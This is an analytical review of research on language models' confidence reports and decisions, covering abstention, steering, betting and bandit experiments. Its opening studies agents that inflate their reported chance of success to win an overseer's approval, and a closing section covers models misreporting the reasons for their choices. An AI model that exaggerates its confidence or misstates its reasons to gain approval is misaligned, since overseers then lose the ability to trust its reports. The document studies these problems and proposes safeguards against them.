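An overseer who knows the incentives can still make good decisions from false reports. If the company wants to approve every change with at least a 60% chance of working, it can set the threshold at 80%. Agents whose changes have a 60% to 80% chance will then exaggerate to 80% and be approved, while those with lower chances will not. This works only if approval is always worth the same amount and that amount is small enough. If approval were worth 0.25, agents with chances as low as 50% would claim certainty to get it, and no threshold could keep them out.

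An audit might not catch the exaggeration quickly. By Lovén and colleagues' bound, about 600 tasks would be enough to detect an inflation of 10 percentage points with a 5% risk of either kind of error, and the number grows with the inverse square of the inflation. An agent could also stay calibrated by reporting its average success rate on every task, like the doctor who told all ten patients 30%. If that average was above the threshold, the agent would get approval every time. Lovén and colleagues avoid this by requiring each report to match the chance of success for that task.

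To test the theory, they gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 100 tasks in arithmetic, general knowledge and programming. For each task they sampled up to 32 answers and selected the one with the best total of calibration score and approval bonus. With 32 answers to choose from, adding a large bonus raised the squared error of the selected answers' confidence by 41%. On hard tasks with a threshold of 0.7, 65.8% of the selected answers had a confidence between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with 18.6% when they sampled only one answer. The same patterns appeared with two other small models.

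This is weak evidence about trained models. The selection rule included the bonus, so it was bound to favour answers above the threshold. The confidence was an average of token probabilities, not a number the model reported. The researchers had tried asking for a number, but 93% of the selected answers came with a confidence of 100% and the rest with 95%. No model was trained in the experiment, so none could learn to exaggerate. A model in training might not discover that exaggerating helps, because with a sharp threshold, an honest agent that varies its reports only slightly never reaches the level that earns approval.

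Lovén and colleagues suggest two ways to keep the reports honest. One is to have the agent hand tasks below the threshold to a person or a more capable system, under rules it can't evade. The other is to have a separate critic, rewarded only for calibration, report the confidence instead. This removes the incentive to exaggerate, but the critic needs as much information about the agent's chances of success as the agent has.

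### Do calibrated reports lead to better decisions?

Damani and colleagues' reward can be derived from decisions about whether to answer. Take a test with threshold t, on which a right answer scores 1 − t, a wrong one scores −t and abstaining scores 0. Answering has a positive expected score when the chance of being right is above t. Suppose a model that reports confidence c must answer at every threshold below c and abstain at every threshold above it. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, a right answer then scores c − c²/2 and a wrong one scores −c²/2, exactly half the amounts in Damani and colleagues' reward. Tan and colleagues prove that every reward meeting their basic conditions against gaming is a weighted mixture of such tests, apart from added constants.

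So training a model to report well is equivalent to training it to make good answer-or-abstain decisions at every threshold at once, provided that something, such as a short program, carries out those decisions. Yuan trained a model to sort bank customers' messages, using only records of whether its earlier choices had been right, and had a program accept each choice to which the model gave a probability of at least 95%. When the model had learned only from its successes, the program accepted 91.6% of its choices, and 94.2% of those were right. When the model had been trained with the squared error, on failures as well as successes, the program accepted 74.3%, and 98.6% of those were right.

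Without such a program, the model has to apply the threshold itself, and the reward for calibrated reports doesn't train it to do so. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that models including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash hardly ever abstained, even when the prompt set a severe penalty for errors. A program that applied the right threshold to the models' stated confidence would have raised their scores. However, that confidence was badly calibrated on the hardest test, so the study doesn't show how a model with calibrated reports would behave. By contrast, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that stated confidence helped to predict when models would abstain.

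A developer can also directly train the decision to answer or abstain. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attempt to put a threshold in each prompt and penalize errors accordingly, but the model's refusal rate didn't change with the threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which also caused the overconfidence in the gene experiment. In a group where some replies abstain and the rest are wrong, the division makes a penalty of 9 count no more than a penalty of 1, so the model can't learn to be more careful when the penalty is larger.

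He and colleagues dropped the division and scaled down the largest penalties as training went on. Qwen3-4B-Base then abstained on about 19% of questions when the prompt asked for 10% accuracy and on 49% when it asked for 90%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The model had learned to adjust its decisions, but it still fell short of the requested accuracy at the strictest setting. It also reported no confidence, so we can't tell whether its decisions would have agreed with its reports.

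Damani and colleagues trained a model's reported confidence but did not test whether its choices followed those reports when the stakes changed. Earlier work also left a gap in multi-step decisions. According to *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), previous calibration rewards scored confidence in a single output, and none trained an agent to predict whether it would eventually succeed at a long task.

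## Does a model use its confidence when it decides whether to answer?

A model could report its confidence accurately and still ignore it when choosing what to do. The easiest choice to study is whether to answer a question or abstain. Since answers are usually stated without hedging, studying that choice also tests the threshold view of belief. If that view fits language models, they should answer when their confidence is above some level and abstain otherwise.

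In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026), Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Princeton tested whether models use their confidence when deciding whether to answer. They gave 1,000 SimpleQA questions, each with four options, to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B, all of which newer models have since replaced. One question was who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and the options were Linus Pauling, Michael Sugeno, Kazuo Tanaka and Golden Gate.

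### A confidence and a threshold

The researchers describe the choice in two stages. The model forms a confidence C in its best answer, then compares it with a threshold T. It abstains with probability

P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + exp((C − T)/τ))

where τ measures how gradual the switch is. If τ is close to zero, the model always answers above the threshold and never below it.

In the first phase, the models had to choose one of the four options. The researchers took the token probability of the chosen option and corrected it with temperature scaling fitted on a separate set of questions. They also showed each model its answer in a new query and asked it to rate its confidence on a ten-step verbal scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The researchers had not yet mentioned abstaining, so neither measure could reflect a decision to abstain.

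In the second phase, the models saw the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them. Its wrong answers fell from 36.3% to 13.4%, but its right answers also fell, from 63.7% to 30.0%. If a right answer earned one point and an abstention earned none, abstaining this often would raise its score only if the test deducted more than about 1.5 points for each error.

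GPT-4o's confidence in the first phase helped predict when it would abstain in the second. The fitted threshold was about 77% and τ was about 20 percentage points. With those values, the formula gives a 79% chance of abstaining at a confidence of 50%, and a 34% chance at 90%. This change is much more gradual than the sharp cut-off in the simplest version of the threshold view, although errors in measuring confidence would also make a sharp cut-off look gradual.

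The researchers checked whether something other than confidence explained the pattern, such as the question's difficulty, topic or wording, or how easy it was to find relevant text on Wikipedia. Confidence had about ten times the effect of any of these, but it left most of the variation in whether the model abstained unexplained. Confidence alone scored 0.11 on a scale where 0 means no better than knowing the overall abstention rate and 1 means perfect prediction.

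The models differed widely in how cautious they were:

| Model | Right when it had to answer | Abstained when it could | Fitted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 38% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 74% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 67.5% |

DeepSeek had the highest accuracy and abstention rate, and Gemma had the lowest of both. If these thresholds came from expected utility, GPT-4o would be weighting an error about 3.3 times as heavily as a right answer, and Gemma about 0.6 times. But the thresholds may instead differ because the models interpreted the prompt differently. The prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one. A model may therefore have chosen the fifth option because it rated all the other options as wrong, rather than because it was unsure which was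 right.

### Changing Gemma's activations

Confidence could predict abstention without causing it. In the third phase, the researchers therefore intervened on Gemma 3 27B, whose activations they could read and change. They took questions that Gemma had answered correctly in the second phase and calculated a margin for each:

margin = probability of the best answer − probability of abstaining

Researchers averaged Gemma's activations over 25 questions with large margins and over 25 with small margins. The difference between the two averages gave them a direction in activation space. On 500 other questions, they shifted Gemma's activations along this direction or against it.

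Gemma abstained on about 28% of questions when its confidence was not pushed either way, on 66.5% under the strongest push towards low confidence, and on 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence. From the low-confidence extreme to the high-confidence one, its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%, but its correct answers rose from about 20% of all questions to about 50% because it answered many more.

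The intervention could have worked by changing Gemma's confidence or by changing the rule that turns confidence into a choice. The researchers measured the first by the change in the margin, and the second by how much more likely Gemma became to abstain at a given level of confidence in its best answer. They attributed 67.1% of the effect to the change in confidence and 26.2% to the change in the rule. They estimated that another 39% bypassed both routes. The three figures are not shares of a fixed total, since they add up to about 132%, which the researchers attribute to the nonlinearity of the formula.

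A more serious problem is that the margin doesn't measure confidence alone. Gemma always gave whichever of the five options had the highest probability, so it abstained exactly when the margin was negative. The researchers built their direction from the margin and found that pushing along it changed the margin. They then used that change to explain abstention, an explanation that is close to true by definition.

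Suppose an intervention only makes Gemma less likely to choose the fifth option, abstaining. Without intervention, its best answer had an average probability of 0.37 and abstaining had 0.25. If the probability of abstaining falls to 0.10 and the relative probabilities of the four answers stay the same, the best answer rises to 0.44, because the probabilities must add up to 1. Its margin over abstaining then rises from 0.12 to 0.34. The analysis would count this as a large gain in confidence, even though Gemma is no more confident about which of the four answers is right.

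Kumaran and colleagues argue that a steering direction should come from the situation in which they apply it, so that steering changes the confidence Gemma actually uses. They built the direction only from correct answers, so it doesn't simply separate right from wrong. Steering with it strongly affects whether Gemma answers. But to show that confidence is responsible, they would need a direction built from the first phase, when Gemma couldn't abstain, and evidence that this direction changes confidence measured in the same way.

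### Following an instructed threshold

In the fourth phase, the researchers told the models which threshold to use, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. Each model had to silently estimate how likely its answer was to be right, give the answer if this estimate was above the threshold, and otherwise ask for help. GPT-4o abstained more often when the threshold was higher and when its first-phase confidence was lower. Predictions of whether it would abstain scored 0.11 on the scale above when they used only the threshold, and 0.24 when they also used its first-phase confidence.

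GPT-4o did not closely follow the instruction to answer if its confidence was above a given threshold. A model with 80% confidence that followed it exactly would be equally likely to answer or abstain at a threshold of 80%, but GPT-4o reached that point at a threshold of about 46%. For 60% confidence, the fitted formula gives a threshold of about 10%, so GPT-4o would abstain about half the time on such questions even when told to answer if it was more than 10% sure.

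GPT-4o may have followed its instructions more closely than this suggests. The researchers divided its raw scores by 4.1 to make its confidence match its accuracy, and GPT-4o may compare the threshold with a number other than this corrected confidence. However, the corrected confidence predicted abstention better than the uncorrected one.

Gemma's behaviour depended heavily on the prompt's wording. With the prompt used for GPT-4o, it abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 rewordings and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. With that prompt, both the threshold and Gemma's confidence affected its choices, but there was little sign of this with the original prompt.

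The fourth phase also adds to the doubt about the steering experiment. The researchers found that when GPT-4o was told to follow a threshold, the probability it gave its best answer already reflected that instruction. Once they accounted for this probability, knowing the threshold added little to their ability to predict whether the model would abstain. They conclude that such probabilities reflect the decision rather than the confidence that led to it. The margin in the steering experiment came from the same kind of probability, measured while Gemma could abstain.

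The models that Wang and colleagues tested had to work out their own threshold for answering, and they hardly ever abstained, even when errors carried a severe penalty. Models may be able to apply a threshold without being able to choose a sensible one. This is only one possible explanation, because the two studies also used different models and questions.

### Predicting decisions better than truth

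Verbal confidence helped to predict abstention in all four models, even after controlling for token probabilities. This is surprising because verbal confidence was the worse guide to which answers were right, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for token probabilities.

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, argues that verbal confidence mainly reflects how ready a model is to stand by its answer. In the experiment, a model first answered a question. In a separate query, it saw its answer and stated its confidence, either on the ten-step scale or as a number from 0 to 100. In a third query, it saw the answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". The confidence query did not mention this decision.

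Kumaran then calculated two AUROCs for each measure of confidence, one for separating right answers from wrong ones and one for separating the answers the model gives to the user from those it withholds. The gap between them is

gap = AUROC for the decision − AUROC for correctness

A positive gap means that confidence predicts what the model will do better than it predicts whether the model is right. These are the two AUROCs, correctness first, for four models that answered multiple-choice SimpleQA questions without reasoning:

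| Model | Ten-step scale | Number from 0 to 100 | Token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.560, 0.786 | 0.555, 0.780 | 0.623, 0.765 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.533, 0.796 | 0.508, 0.608 | 0.663, 0.635 |
| GPT-4o | 0.587, 0.707 | 0.606, 0.842 | 0.742, 0.845 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.557, 0.653 | 0.629, 0.879 | 0.734, 0.673 |

Kumaran also tested the same models on MMLU-Pro, a harder set of ten-option questions. Across the eight combinations of model and test, the gap ranged from +0.05 to +0.26 for the ten-step scale and from −0.05 to +0.25 for numbers. For calibrated token probabilities, it ranged from −0.06 to +0.14 and was not reliably different from zero.

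Verbal confidence can have a larger gap than token probabilities without predicting decisions any better. GPT-4o's token probabilities and stated numerical confidence predicted its decisions about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.845 and 0.842, but the numerical confidence had the larger gap because it was worse at predicting correctness. But for Gemma 4 and Qwen 3, one form of verbal confidence predicted decisions much better than token probabilities did.

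The result held when Kumaran removed cautious wording from the prompt. The standard prompt for the decision included a warning, as in the earlier study, that some questions had no correct option. Without the warning, GPT-4o withheld 34.6% of its SimpleQA answers instead of 72.2%. The gap for its stated numbers fell only from +0.24 to +0.22, while the gap for token probabilities fell from +0.10 to +0.02.

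### Two accounts of the gap

We should expect a positive gap from any agent that acts on imperfect confidence. Suppose a doctor treats every patient whose chance of illness she puts above 10%. Her stated credence predicts perfectly whom she will treat, but it predicts who is ill only as well as her medical knowledge allows. She is still reporting how likely she thinks illness is, not how ready she is to treat.

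Kumaran recognizes this and compares two accounts. In the noisy-estimate account, verbal confidence is the model's evidence that its answer is right plus random error. In the commitment account, it is the same evidence plus an inclination to commit that is unrelated to whether the answer is right. In both, the model withholds its answer when verbal confidence falls below a threshold, so both predict a positive gap.

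To decide between these accounts, Kumaran used calibrated token probability as a stand-in for the evidence and fitted a straight line for each model and test to predict verbal confidence from it. If the line predicts 80% for an answer and the model reports 95%, the residual is +15 points. Kumaran expected this residual to predict neither correctness nor the decision whether to answer under the noisy-estimate account, and only the decision under the commitment account.

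After removing what the ten-step scale shared with token probability, Kumaran found that the leftover predicted the decision in all eight combinations, with a median AUROC of 0.64. Its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, about chance. When Kumaran instead removed from token probability what it shared with the ten-step scale, the leftover predicted both correctness (median AUROC 0.69) and the decision (0.63). Kumaran concludes that verbal confidence contains an inclination to commit.

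This conclusion doesn't follow, because the noisy-estimate account makes the same prediction. On that account, the model compares its verbal confidence, including any error, with the threshold. Suppose the evidence for each of two answers supports 70% confidence, but random error lowers the model's verbal confidence to 60% for the first and raises it to 80% for the second. With a 70% threshold, the model withholds the first answer and gives the second. The errors predict the decisions perfectly but carry no information about correctness, which is the pattern Kumaran takes as support for the commitment account.

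The two accounts have the same mathematical form. In both, the decision is determined by the evidence plus something unrelated to correctness. They differ only in whether we call that addition an error in the model's credence or an inclination to commit. The analysis counts against a third possibility, that the error enters only when the model puts its confidence into words. In that case, the error wouldn't affect the decision, so the leftover shouldn't predict it.

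Kumaran also argues from the leftover's AUROC for correctness, which was below 0.5 in several combinations and as low as 0.40. Answers with more leftover confidence were therefore less often right, which hidden evidence of correctness could not produce. However, the subtraction itself can produce this pattern. On MMLU-Pro, 98.6% of the numbers Gemma 4 gave were exactly 100, and subtracting a line that rises with token probability from a constant leaves a remainder that falls as token probability rises. The leftover's AUROC for correctness there was 0.215, close to the 0.21 that would result from reversing token probability's ranking, which had an AUROC of 0.79. Kumaran treats that combination as unusable, but stated confidences that cluster near the top of the ten-step scale could cause a milder version of the same reversal.

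The comparison also changes the timing and context, not just the measure of confidence. Token probabilities are taken before the model has answered. The queries about confidence and the decision both come later and begin by showing the model its earlier answer. The two replies may agree partly because the model is reviewing the same answer in nearly the same context and makes the same mistakes both times.

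### Models that reason first

Kumaran repeated the experiment with four models that reason before answering: Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Think, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 235B in its reasoning mode. The four tests included Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Verbal confidence predicted the decision whether to answer better than it predicted correctness in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and test. The median gap in AUROC was +0.16, with a range from −0.08 to +0.27. On MMLU-Pro, for example, GPT-oss-120B's verbal confidence had an AUROC of 0.77 for correctness and 0.96 for the decision.

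Token probabilities were available for only seven of these combinations, and their gap was again close to zero. They are a weaker stand-in for evidence here because a reasoning model has usually settled on an answer by the time it writes one, so the answer's probability is close to 1 whatever doubts came up during the reasoning. Kumaran therefore usually stopped the reasoning when it was 95% complete and asked for the current answer. Even so, verbal confidence predicted correctness better than token probability in four of the seven combinations. If verbal confidence contains more evidence of correctness than token probability does, subtracting token probability can't remove all of that evidence.

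Models withheld wrong answers more often than right ones in every combination, with and without reasoning. The difference ranged from about 3 to 26 percentage points.

### A decision before the question

If verbal confidence reflects a readiness to commit, that readiness might already exist inside the model when it finishes answering. To look for it, Kumaran recorded Gemma 4 31B's activations just after it answered each SimpleQA question, before any mention of abstaining. Kumaran then trained one probe on these activations to predict whether the answer was right, and another to predict whether Gemma would later withhold it.

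The probe for the model's decision whether to answer reached an AUROC of 0.94, compared with about 0.66 for the correctness probe. The decision probe also outperformed a prediction that combined both forms of verbal confidence with token probability, by about 0.12. When Kumaran used activations from the end of the question, before the options and the answer, the AUROC fell to 0.68 for the decision and 0.53 for correctness. Gemma 3 27B gave similar results after its answer, with 0.95 for the decision and 0.64 for correctness.

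Some of this difference is inevitable. The model's own computation produces the decision, so the activations can contain nearly everything that determines it. Whether an answer is right depends on the world, and no probe can extract a fact that the model never learned. If a model had a sincere but poorly informed credence, a probe would also predict its decisions better than it predicted whether its answers were right.

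The activations in Gemma 4 also fell into two clusters along the direction that predicted the decision. The smaller cluster contained 15.7% of the answers, close to the 15.3% that Gemma withheld. This is the closest either study comes to finding a yes-or-no state, like an outright belief, alongside a graded confidence. However, a probe trained to separate two groups tends to exaggerate the gap between them, so the clusters might be less distinct in the network than in the probe's output.

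Kumaran then steered Gemma 4 in a way that avoids the main fault of the earlier experiment. The steering direction came from the difference between answers with high and low verbal confidence, recorded before Gemma had the option to abstain. Kumaran also removed the part that overlapped with the matching direction for token probability. Steering towards low confidence made Gemma withhold more answers. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because Gemma already withheld so few.

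The part of the token-probability direction that didn't overlap with verbal confidence also affected the decision, so Gemma 4 apparently uses more than one kind of information when it decides. In Gemma 3, the directions for verbal confidence and token probability were too similar for Kumaran to separate. The steering is better evidence than the correlations are that something connected with verbal confidence affects decisions. But it doesn't show whether it is a credence or a readiness to commit, since changing either should change what Gemma does.

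### What would count against readiness to commit?

Stakes should change a model's decision threshold but not its credence, so a researcher could test the two readings by telling a model how serious an error would be before asking for its confidence. If its decisions changed but its confidence stayed the same, verbal confidence would look like a credence. If its confidence fell as errors became more serious, verbal confidence would look more like readiness to commit. Kumaran's two prompts don't test this, because the model stated its confidence before it saw either of them.

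Another test is to present the model's answer as a stranger's, so that the model has no reason to stand by it, and ask how likely it is to be right. If the leftover part of the model's original confidence also predicted this new rating, that part would probably reflect a mistaken judgement about the answer rather than an inclination to commit to it. The earlier evidence that models are more confident in a wrong answer when it appears as their own gives some support to the commitment reading. But a model might also sincerely overrate its own answers.

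A third test would repeat Kumaran's experiment on a model trained with Damani and colleagues' reward, which improved how well a model's reported confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. If the training made the model's reports more accurate but the model still withheld the same answers, its reported confidence could no longer be a readout of its readiness to answer.

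## Do models bet and act on the probabilities they state?

A bet is a stricter test of whether a model acts on its stated credence than a decision about whether to answer a question. That decision is a simple choice, and researchers usually have to guess the threshold behind it. In a bet, the stated credence, the price and the model's utility function together determine which side the model should take and how much it should stake.

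In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models* (2025), Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues ran this test on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small. Newer models have since replaced all seven.

### Betting at market prices

The researchers took 366 questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. All opened after the models' training data ended. The researchers measured each model's credence in two ways, by asking for a number and by comparing the token probabilities of "T" and "F". They then showed the model the market's probability, gave it an imaginary $100 and told it which utility function to maximize.

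One question was whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. The market's probability was 0.454, so a ticket that paid $1 if this happened cost 45.4 cents. Suppose a model's credence is 0.554. At that credence, the ticket pays 55.4 cents on average, so the model should bet on Yes. If its utility is linear, meaning that every dollar counts the same, it should stake the whole $100, which would become $122 on average at that credence.

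If its utility is the logarithm of its money, large losses hurt much more, and it should stake less. With a credence of p and a price of m, it should choose the fraction f of its money that maximizes

p × ln(1 − f + f/m) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − f)

Setting the slope to zero gives

f = (p − m) / (1 − m)

which gamblers call the Kelly criterion. Here f is 0.1/0.546, or about 0.183, so the model should bet $18.30 on Yes. If its credence were below the price, it should bet on No instead, and the fraction would be (m − p)/m.

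The models often bet against their stated credences. No model's bets matched its stated credence more than 79% of the time, whichever utility function or measure of credence was used, and some models, including the GPT models, bet against it more than half the time. With logarithmic utility, most models' bets were further from the right amount, on average, than if they had bet nothing or had given every event a 50% probability.

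The mistakes were not random. The correlation between the sides a model took under linear utility and those it took under logarithmic utility was about 0.85 to 0.90. Most of the models could also work out a bet when the right credence was obvious. When the event was a fair coin landing heads, at a price of 0.25 or 0.75, GPT-4o and both Gemini models staked exactly the right amounts, and every model except Gemma took the right side each time. (One of the examples in the coin prompt was wrong, giving a stake of $13.30 where the formula gives $40, but this shouldn't affect which side a model takes.)

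### Why a model might bet on the wrong side

The doctor who reported a credence of 0.05 and still ordered treatment could have had several reasons. Similar ones apply to a model that bets against its stated credence:

- Misreport: the number it gave was never its credence.
- Faulty execution: it had the credence but chose the wrong bet for it.
- Different utilities: it was pursuing something other than the aim in the prompt.
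- Changed context: its credence, or whatever produces its answers, was different by the time it bet.

Changed context is hard to rule out here, because the models saw the price only when they had to bet. At least 100 people had forecast each question, so the price was good evidence, and a rational agent would often move its credence towards it. But moving part of the way would not change the side it should take. Suppose a model's credence is 0.60 and falls to 0.50 when it sees the price of 0.454. It should still bet on Yes, but its stake under logarithmic utility falls from about $27 to $8. A model that fully adopted the price would have no reason to bet. The prompt required a bet, so it would choose a side arbitrarily and match its earlier credence about half the time.

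Pal and colleagues also describe their instructions in two ways. In the main text, they say they told the models that the market was fair and free of arbitrage. A model that took "fair" to mean that the price was the true probability would expect no profit from betting. In the sample prompt in their appendix, they instead call the market inefficient and tell the model to form its own estimate before comparing it with the price. This gives the model a reason to bet, but the new estimate may differ from the credence it stated earlier. Scoring each bet against the new estimate would have helped distinguish a revised credence from a failure to act on one.

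Some mismatches may come from how the researchers measured credence. Reward training can push token probabilities towards 0 and 1, as explained earlier. Suppose a model gives the token "T" a probability of 0.01 for an unlikely event, and the market price is 0.10. By that measure, the model should bet on No. But if it can reason before betting and estimates the chance at 0.15, it will bet on Yes. It then appears to bet against its own belief, though its credence may never have been as low as 0.01.

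A model may also have misunderstood what makes a bet good. If its credence in Yes is 0.40 and the price of Yes is 0.30, it should buy Yes, even though No is more likely. A model that always backed the more likely outcome would wrongly buy No, which would be faulty execution.

For these seven models, a probability stated in one prompt poorly predicted a bet made in another. This does not establish that the models act against their beliefs, and Smolin and Wilder found that actions fit beliefs much more closely in more capable models.

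### New evidence and challenged answers

The same team also tested whether the models revised their probabilities sensibly when given new evidence. They used medical records of 767 patients, some with diabetes, and randomly split each patient's measurements into two sets. A model gave a probability of diabetes after seeing one set and another after seeing both. The model also estimated how probable the new measurements would be with and without diabetes, and the researchers used Bayes' rule to calculate what its second probability should have been.

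The average squared gap between the calculated probability and the one the model gave was 0.06 for Llama, equivalent to a difference of about 24 percentage points. For the other models it was between 0.11 and 0.25, or roughly 33 to 50 points. For every model except GPT-4o, the second probability predicted the diagnosis less accurately than the first, even though the model had more information. It was also less accurate than the calculated probability. By contrast, Chen and colleagues often found that models' own rules of thumb did better than exact calculation from the models' stated figures.

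These probabilities came from a single token, "T" or "F", and the models had no chance to reason first. They may therefore show how badly the models combined several measurements in one step, rather than how the models would revise a considered opinion.

In a third experiment, the researchers challenged the models' answers with remarks such as "Are you sure your answer to the initial question is correct?" A user's doubt is some evidence, so a model that changes its answer isn't necessarily inconsistent, but it should give up its less confident answers more readily. The researchers sorted each model's answers into ten groups by confidence and calculated how often it kept the answers in each group. A model scored 1 if this rate rose steadily with confidence and −1 if it fell steadily.

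When the researchers measured confidence by token probabilities, the average scores over four sets of questions were 0.88 for GPT-4o mini, 0.84 for GPT-4o, 0.44 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04 for Llama. Whether Llama looked consistent depended mostly on how they measured its confidence. On SimpleQA, it scored −0.89 with token probabilities, so it was more likely to abandon answers in which it seemed more confident, but it scored +0.64 when they measured confidence by how often it repeated an answer.

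The score also doesn't measure how much more often a model gives up wrong answers than right ones. When challenged across the four sets, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave up about 39% of its right answers and 73% of its wrong ones, while GPT-4o gave up 23% and 40%. Gemini therefore distinguished right answers from wrong ones better, despite its lower score.

Simple instructions helped somewhat. When the researchers told Llama to hold on to beliefs it was confident in and be flexible about the rest, its average score, with confidence measured by repeated answers, rose from 0.59 to 0.75. Asking it to state its confidence along with its answer had a similar effect.

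### Does calibration predict consistency?

A developer might hope that a well-calibrated model will also act on its probabilities. Pal and colleagues ranked the seven models by consistency and by calibration and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. They did the same for accuracy.

| Kind of consistency | Correlation with calibration | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Updating on medical evidence | 0.96 | 0.96 |
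| Betting, token probabilities, linear utility | −0.46 | 0.54 |
| Betting, token probabilities, logarithmic utility | −0.25 | 0.64 |
| Betting, verbal confidence, linear utility | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Betting, verbal confidence, logarithmic utility | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| Standing by answers, token probabilities | 0.16 | 0.24 |

The researchers interpret the negative correlations as a sign that well-calibrated models bet against their beliefs more often. But with only seven models, a correlation needs a magnitude of about 0.79 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and none of the betting correlations is close to that. They give no reason to expect a calibrated model to bet consistently, but they don't show that calibration makes betting less consistent.

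The figures of 0.96 are large partly because the researchers used a model's second probability of diabetes to measure its consistency, calibration and accuracy. A model that gave erratic second probabilities would therefore do badly on all three.

### Right reasoning, greedy choice

In Pal and colleagues' betting test, the model stated its credence in one prompt and bet in another. What a model states and what it does can also differ within a single reply. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested three sizes of Gemma 2, a family of open models from 2024, on a multi-armed bandit problem. The model chooses among coloured buttons, each of which gives a random reward around a fixed average that the model doesn't know. It has 50 presses to collect as much reward as possible, so it has to balance pressing the best button so far against trying others that may be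 better.

A standard rule, called the upper confidence bound, gives each button the value

average reward so far + √(2 × ln(total presses) / presses of this button)

and picks the button with the highest value. The second term favours buttons that the agent has rarely pressed. An untried button has an infinite value, so the rule tries every button once before it repeats any.

The researchers told the largest model, Gemma 2 27B, to write out this rule, calculate the values and act on them. It worked out the right button 87% of the time. When it did, it pressed that button in only 21% of cases, and in 58% (64% according to the paper's introduction) it made the greedy choice, pressing the best of the buttons it had already tried. In one reply, after pressing blue four times and green seven times, it noted that the other buttons had infinite values, wrote that it would explore them later, and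 pressed green.

A change in context can't easily explain this, because the model received no new information between its calculation and its choice. A different utility function could explain it, if the model gave more weight to the next reward than to the total. But the model was told to follow the rule and had worked out what the rule required, so faulty execution seems the most likely explanation. The percentages probably make the fault look more varied than it was. Pressing a familiar button counts as an error as long as any button remains untried, so a model that stops exploring early repeats the same mistake on every later press.

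Schmied and colleagues then trained the 2B and 9B models using the buttons' payoffs as the reward. This narrowed the gap between each model's reward and an ideal player's. With ten buttons, the share of buttons the 2B model tried rose by 12 percentage points, though it still explored too little. Adding a bonus point to the reward for each new button raised the share tried from 50% to 70%.

The researchers conclude that reward training narrowed the gap between knowing and doing. However, they measured the gap directly in the 27B model, while their main training results come from the two smaller models. A model could learn to try more buttons without following its own calculations any more closely. Trying more buttons did matter a great deal. When the researchers made a 27B model without reward training try every button once at the start, it did almost as well as the standard rule.

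### When the prompt gives the odds

Researchers can remove much of the uncertainty about a model's credences by telling it the probabilities. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models and 360 people choices between two gambles, one of which might be a 70% chance of $100. The researchers compared these choices with those of an agent that always maximizes its expected payoff.

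The choices of the leading reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, correlated with the ideal agent's at 0.86 to 1. The correlation was below 0.5 for their conversational counterparts, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and for Claude Haiku 4.5. For people it was only 0.14, probably because the researchers had picked gambles on which people tend not to maximize expected payoff.

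An agent that dislikes risk may sensibly prefer a certain $60 to a 70% chance of $100, even though the gamble has a higher expected payoff. But the conversational models also tended to change their choices when the researchers listed the same two gambles in the opposite order, which no stable utility function can explain. Order had almost no effect on the reasoning models.

The researchers also replaced the stated odds with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs. All the leading models then behaved less like the ideal agent, and the conversational ones changed much more. A model that bets well on stated odds may therefore bet badly when it has to work out the odds from experience, as an agent usually must.

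Comparisons between related models suggest that training for mathematical reasoning accounts for much of the difference between the groups. For example, Qwen2.5-Math-7B behaved much more like the ideal agent than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. But reward training may not be responsible. Ge and colleagues compared versions of open models saved at successive stages of training and found no systematic effect from either preference training or reward training on checkable answers. They suggest that the models diverged earlier, when developers trained them to imitate example answers. All of these results come from variations of only three pairs of gambles.

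### The reason a model gives

A model can also misreport why it chose something. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) asked GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B to choose between pairs of drugs, policies or software products, and then to name the attribute that mattered most. For example, each drug was rated low, medium or high for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Neither option in a pair was better on every attribute.

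The researchers inferred what drove the choices by fitting a formula to 400 problems per theme:

ln(P(A) / (1 − P(A))) = constant + sum over attributes of [weight × (A's level − B's level)]

Suppose the fitted weights are 1.5 for efficacy and 1 for safety, and drug A is one level better on efficacy and two levels better on safety. Efficacy then contributes 1.5 to the case for A and safety contributes 2, so under the formula, safety counts as the main reason for choosing A.

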